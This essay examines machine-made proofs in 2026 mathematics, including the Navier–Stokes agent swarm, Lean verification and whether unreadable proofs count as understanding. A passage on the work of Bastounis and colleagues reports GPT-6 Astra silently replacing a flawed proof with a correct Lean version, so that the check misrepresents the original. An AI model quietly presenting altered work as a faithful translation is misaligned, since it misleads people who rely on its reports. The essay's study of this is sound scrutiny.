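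Out of habit, Venkatesh looked at the problem on a clock with a prime number of hours, where one can divide and take logarithms as at school. After some algebra, he saw that the primes dividing ab + 1 cause trouble and dealt with them. AlphaProof went straight to a clock with ab + 1 hours, which is seven in the example. On that clock, infinitely many values of n make both numbers 0, and infinitely many others make them b + 1 and a + 1. If the greatest common divisor is eventually constant, ab + 1 must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. It is too large to do so unless a and b are both 1, so that is the only solution.

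AlphaProof's choice covers all the primes at once, but division often fails on such a clock, and Venkatesh finds it mentally tiring to work with. Prime clocks are a basic concept of number theory partly because they suit people who learned ordinary arithmetic first, which gives a machine no reason to prefer them.

The major proofs of 2026 still rely on existing theory, so they don't yet show machines replacing concepts with search. The unit distance construction uses a theorem about towers of number fields, and the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis had to build whole established theories before it could use them. If anything, these models use more theory than a human specialist would. But they learned mathematics from human writing, so their use of theory is poor evidence of how a machine would do mathematics without that training.

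Search is also limited by how fast the number of possible statements grows. Barkeshli and colleagues consider a program that takes a few statements, joins every pair with "and", and then does the same with the results. Ten statements become about 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶, then 10³². If a machine could just manage the fourth round, making it a billion times faster would still leave it far short of completing the fifth. The researchers conclude that AI, like human mathematicians, will have to keep to parts of mathematics that good definitions can compress. It would almost certainly need concepts of some kind, though they might differ from ours.

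More calculation can create a need for new concepts. If machines find patterns faster, mathematicians will have more to explain. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) argues that mathematicians often find a pattern by calculating and then build a theory to explain it. For example, Euler found that treating 1 + 2 + 3 + … as −1/12 gave consistent results in several problems, and mathematicians explained why about a century later.

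Venkatesh's other prediction, that human concepts will be rewritten, has good precedents. Heinrich Weber, who calculated by hand, organized part of number theory around functions with simple values. One of these values solves x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0. Modern textbooks prefer a more elegant function, whose value in the same case solves a cubic equation with a fifteen-digit coefficient. The difference hardly matters to anyone with a computer, but Weber's functions were still useful. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used them to solve a problem posed by Gauss. Mathematicians ignored the proof until after his death, and Venkatesh suspects this was partly because Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

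A concept also has to carry an idea from one person to another, and a machine's preferences may be no help with that. Venkatesh thinks of a group as a muddle of examples, properties and pictures, and uses the axioms when he has to explain it to somebody else. Textbooks usually give three or four. A theorem-proving program called OTTER showed that one is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

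Every group satisfies this equation, because everything on the left cancels except u. OTTER proved the converse, that any system satisfying it is a group, in about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three lines, invites the reader to work out how each leads to the next, and says that he could never use this definition in his course.

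## Does a proof that nobody understands count as research?

OTTER's thirty-line proof shows that a single equation defines a group, but gives a reader almost no idea why. The result is a curiosity, so this hardly matters. In September 2026, OpenAI released a far longer machine-made proof about one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had to decide whether they had wanted more than a correct answer.

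### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. The main one applies Newton's second law at every point of the fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and its second term arises because moving fluid carries its own motion along. The term with the viscosity ν is internal friction, which smooths out differences in speed.

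The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. (Real water can't, so the equations would stop describing it.) Energy alone doesn't rule this out. Imagine a small whirl that keeps halving in width and doubling in speed. Its volume falls to an eighth each time and its energy per unit of volume goes up fourfold, so its total energy halves. Each stage also takes a quarter as long as the one before, because the fluid covers half the distance at twice the speed. If the first stage takes one second, infinitely many stages take only

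1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

Friction and the term for the fluid carrying its own motion both grow eightfold at each stage, so this rough comparison can't show which one dominates. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a weaker sense, but nobody knew whether they stay smooth.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, every smooth flow stays smooth forever if there is no outside force. A concerns unlimited space, and B concerns space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

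Allowing a force makes a breakdown easier to construct. You can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation, and let the force f be whatever is left over. Usually f then becomes infinite too, so the hard part is finding a flow in which the equation's other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), announced on 8 September, presents a flow that proves statements C and D of the problem. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The vortex's centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the energy stays finite.

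The company had started work a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, all running an unreleased model. Nearly a hundred agents first found that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down with no force applied. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used its Codex agent to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

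The written proof is 166 pages long. Liu puts the Lean code at about 230,000 lines, and Gamburd puts it at 616,000. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the introduction to its code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives a figure. But the introduction shows that the code also covers the Euler result, so the larger figure may count both proofs and the smaller one only Navier–Stokes.

The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked together for about a year using Claude and Codex, and in August they found a breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

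On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without a force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) had called this the remaining open question in September, and Liu considers it much harder and more interesting than the forced one. A force of zero counts as smooth, so an unforced breakdown is also an example of a forced one. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. It also has a numerical part, which they had not released when Liu was writing that month.

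### What did the computer check?

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's September result. That confidence in the theorem doesn't automatically extend to the 166 pages that people can read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the statement is still true. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was right.

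They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments add up a contribution from every pair of whole numbers, which shrinks like the inverse cube of the pair's distance from (0, 0) in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in the code. Roughly r pairs are about r from (0, 0), so the paper's total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The paper's version therefore seems to be right, but Lean has checked only the weaker m + 5 version. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

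Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper, though they do not claim it is wrong. Anyone who wants to know why fluids can break down will read the prose, which the computer has not checked.

### Knowing that and knowing why

For some purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. The many results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional in November, even though nobody could follow its proof. On this view, a checked proof counts as knowledge regardless of who can understand it, just as a table of logarithms was useful to people who could not have calculated one.

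In his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics", the geometer William Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Terence Tao quotes the passage in *Mathematics in the age of AI*.

A simple sum shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. A computer can add 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 and get 10,000, which is 100². A person can start with one tile and keep adding L-shaped borders of 3, 5, 7 and more tiles, each of which turns a square into the next larger square. The addition makes the answer certain, but the tiles also show why it is a square and why adding the next odd number always gives another square.

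Thurston's essay describes learning that correct theorems are not always good for a subject. As a young man he proved one result after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought this was partly because outsiders found his papers hard to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think about them as he did. His experience suggests that a fast, reliable source of theorems can drive mathematicians away from a field, even when that source is a person.

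AI proofs can add to collective understanding when people manage to read them. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich says that a week after an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, people used its ideas to refute a conjecture about sums and products of numbers. They could do this because nine mathematicians had understood the first proof and explained it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, says that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding, which is too sweeping for such proofs. The example supports Thurston's view of what makes a proof valuable and shows that a machine can supply ideas for people to build on.

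The mathematician Andreas Thom, whom Gamburd quotes, puts a formal certificate somewhere in between. He compares it to the detection of a new star, which confirms that something is there and leaves people to find out what it is. Thom points out that a mathematical paper used to announce a result, identify the people behind it and add to human understanding all at once; a certificate alone only announces the result.

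### Gamburd's staircase

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, finished on 20 September, Alexander Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of them a human mind has followed. The bottom step is a proof that a person can see as a whole, and the higher steps involve more machinery.

| Proof | What the machine did | What people followed |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any flat map (1976) | Checked nearly 2,000 cases | The strategy and the reduction to those cases |
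| The densest way to pack equal spheres (formally verified in 2014) | Checked the whole proof | The strategy, which one person could explain to another |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force (August 2026) | Helped to find the proof and checked it | The main ideas, which Buckmaster explained to Tao by phone in half an hour |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force (September 2026) | Found, wrote and formalized the proof | Nobody was known to have read all 166 pages, though people presumably could |
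| The top step | Everything | Nothing, because the proof is too complicated to grasp in a lifetime |

Gamburd has no objection to machines on the lower steps, where somebody always understood why the theorem was true. He expects AI to reach the top step soon, because training rewards proofs that the checker accepts, with no extra reward for those that people can read. He worries most that mathematicians will accept a proof nobody understands, by publishing it, giving it a prize or building on it. They would then hold the theorem on authority, as medieval Christians held articles of faith. He sees a small first instance in the Clay Institute's statement of 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled". On its own page about the problem, the institute says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

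One reply is that mathematicians routinely accept results they haven't checked, and that few people understand a typical human paper either. Gamburd answers that such trust is like holding a promissory note, because the demonstration exists and anyone with the training can ask to see it. If a proof is unreadable, even someone with the training can't follow the demonstration.

The distinction is real, but some human proofs are also hard for anyone to work through. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced it as complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap that wasn't filled until 2004. Most people who use the theorem have read very little of the proof, and the experts who know it best are growing old. Writing the proof in Lean would have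 exposed the gap. Anyone can rerun a Lean check with software that no AI company controls, so accepting a theorem because it passed does not mean taking OpenAI's word for it.

An unreadable proof may also not stay unreadable. The Riemann proof looked like the top step when it appeared, but within five days Claude had helped to produce the much shorter edition with explanations. Nobody yet knows whether people will understand the shorter edition. Still, AI companies can reward readable proofs, and a model that has written an illegible proof can help to rewrite it.

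### What mathematicians learn by being stuck

A good explanation might not replace everything mathematicians get from finding a proof themselves. In 2023, DeDeo considered how they know which theorems matter. In an experiment, you can test a factor's importance by removing it, but you can't remove a theorem, since there is no mathematics in which, say, the list of primes ends. According to DeDeo, you learn that theorem A matters to theorem B by trying to prove B, getting stuck, and finding that A gets you past the obstacle. Other people then rely on your account, as they might rely on a friend's opinion of a novel they haven't read.

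If a machine finds all the proofs, nobody has that experience to report. A program could count how often a formal proof uses theorem A, but a trivial fact may appear thousands of times and a deep one only once. DeDeo imagines a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate a theorem because it has a high score.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this argument well. The theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others. As Kontorovich remarks in Quanta Magazine, almost nothing depends directly on whether it is true. But nineteenth-century mathematicians who tried to prove it ran into number systems where factorization is ambiguous, as in

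6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

Mathematicians developed much of the theory of number fields to overcome an obstacle to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's model later used that theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture. If a machine had certified Fermat's theorem in 1800, mathematicians would have had less reason to develop the theory, although they might have done so while trying to understand the certificate.

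DeDeo also defends mistakes. In 1924 Solomon Lefschetz published an incorrect proof of an important theorem that was fruitful enough to found a field. Mathematicians sometimes assume an object they suspect is slightly wrong, use it to find the outline of an argument, and repair it afterwards. A proof assistant lets them postpone a step but won't accept a false one as proved.

DeDeo doesn't expect zombie mathematics to arrive, because mathematicians are too curious to stop exploring. They could, for instance, try to predict what a prover will do and learn from their wrong guesses. His argument also assumes that people get stuck while machines simply grind through a process, but the agents of 2026 get stuck too, and Pharos kept a record of its dead ends. Reading such a record might teach a mathematician where the difficulty lies. DeDeo could fairly answer that this knowledge is still second-hand,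 and companies often keep these records private.

### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao observes that the goals of research used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which attracted other researchers, who trained students and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of everything else they cared about. Tao warns that a measure stops working once people aim at it directly, and that AI makes it easy to do so.

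Tao tries to state what mathematicians want from problem solving and revises his answer four times. He starts with solving as many problems as possible, but that would reward wrong solutions, so he adds verification. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so he adds clear communication. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept the result, and finally it must enter the standard theory of the subject, with the right proof replacing the first one. AI has greatly sped up solving and verification, but the last two stages depend on people and are slow, so Tao expects "proof indigestion", with results piling up faster than anyone can absorb them.

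Even someone who cares only about new theorems has a reason to worry about proofs that nobody understands. Today's models learned from textbooks and papers that generations of mathematicians had reorganized and simplified. Future models might learn as well from machine-made proofs, but nobody has shown this.

Tao suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof "incomplete" if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Judging by Buckmaster's half-hour call, the August result on the Euler equations would probably pass this test. Alpöge says he has not mastered the later steps of the Riemann proof, so by Tao's standard it was unfinished when he released it. It isn't clear who would give the talk on OpenAI's September paper, since it names only the company as its author.

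A result can be recorded before it counts as finished, so the test need not be so harsh as to hide useful theorems. Tao's own list of new projects includes a registry of formalized proofs.

### Who answers for the proof?

After Alpöge's announcement in November, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human could reasonably claim responsibility for such a document. It believes that the way AI companies produce proofs "seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility for scientific work".

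When Lean has checked a proof, readers no longer have to trust anyone's care or honesty to believe the theorem. Someone still has to take responsibility for crediting earlier work, making sure the prose matches the code, and answering questions about the paper. OpenAI's manuscripts have had problems with the first two. The company does take some responsibility by correcting mistakes, as it did after its October release, but a student who gets stuck on a proof can't easily write to the author when the byline is a company.

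In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira describe telling groups of agents to make progress in several areas of science, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. They point out that journals assume an author has checked a paper before a referee sees it. That first check is missing when one person can produce more than they can read.

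The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026 that Tao quotes with approval, assigns credit and responsibility to people, never to automated systems. But a person can be declared responsible for a proof without being able to explain it. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer sets himself a more demanding standard. According to Jiang and colleagues, he tries to break an AI's argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words. Anyone who does all this can reasonably claim responsibility for the result, but doing it for 722 manuscripts would take far too long.

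### How well does AI explain its proofs?

Many of these objections would be weaker if models explained their proofs well, but so far their record is mixed. Tao finds the proofs nearly flawless in spelling, grammar and layout, but says they often explain trivial steps at length and rush through the new idea, or even obscure it. First Proof's reviewers also complained about exposition in October. Gamburd cites *The Economist*'s judgement that OpenAI's 166 pages contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide. He also reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster called the first draft of their own AI-assisted work "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Timothy Gowers thinks machine-written proofs are badly written rather than unreadable, which would make them easier to fix.

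When people write up a proof, the hard parts tend to show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao worries that a model may remove these signs as it polishes the prose, making every step look equally easy. As a young man, he struggled angrily through the papers of Jean Bourgain, a notoriously difficult writer, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

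Models seem to be more helpful when a reader has a precise question. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether one lemma in OpenAI's paper matched the Lean code. In under four minutes it found the extra derivative, gave the page and line numbers, and explained where the difference came from. But the researchers already suspected that lemma, and someone who doesn't understand a proof often doesn't know what to ask.

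None of this measures how much a reader learns. First Proof's reviewers were specialists, who need less explanation than students, and the other judgements are individual mathematicians' impressions of particular papers. Models are also likely to improve. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich assume for the sake of argument that AI can explain its work better than any human, and Kontorovich thinks it is probably already the better teacher. But he doubts that most people will want to spend hours a day learning from a screen, however good the lesson. If he is right, some proofs will go unread even after they become easy to follow, unless mathematicians still want to discuss them with one another.
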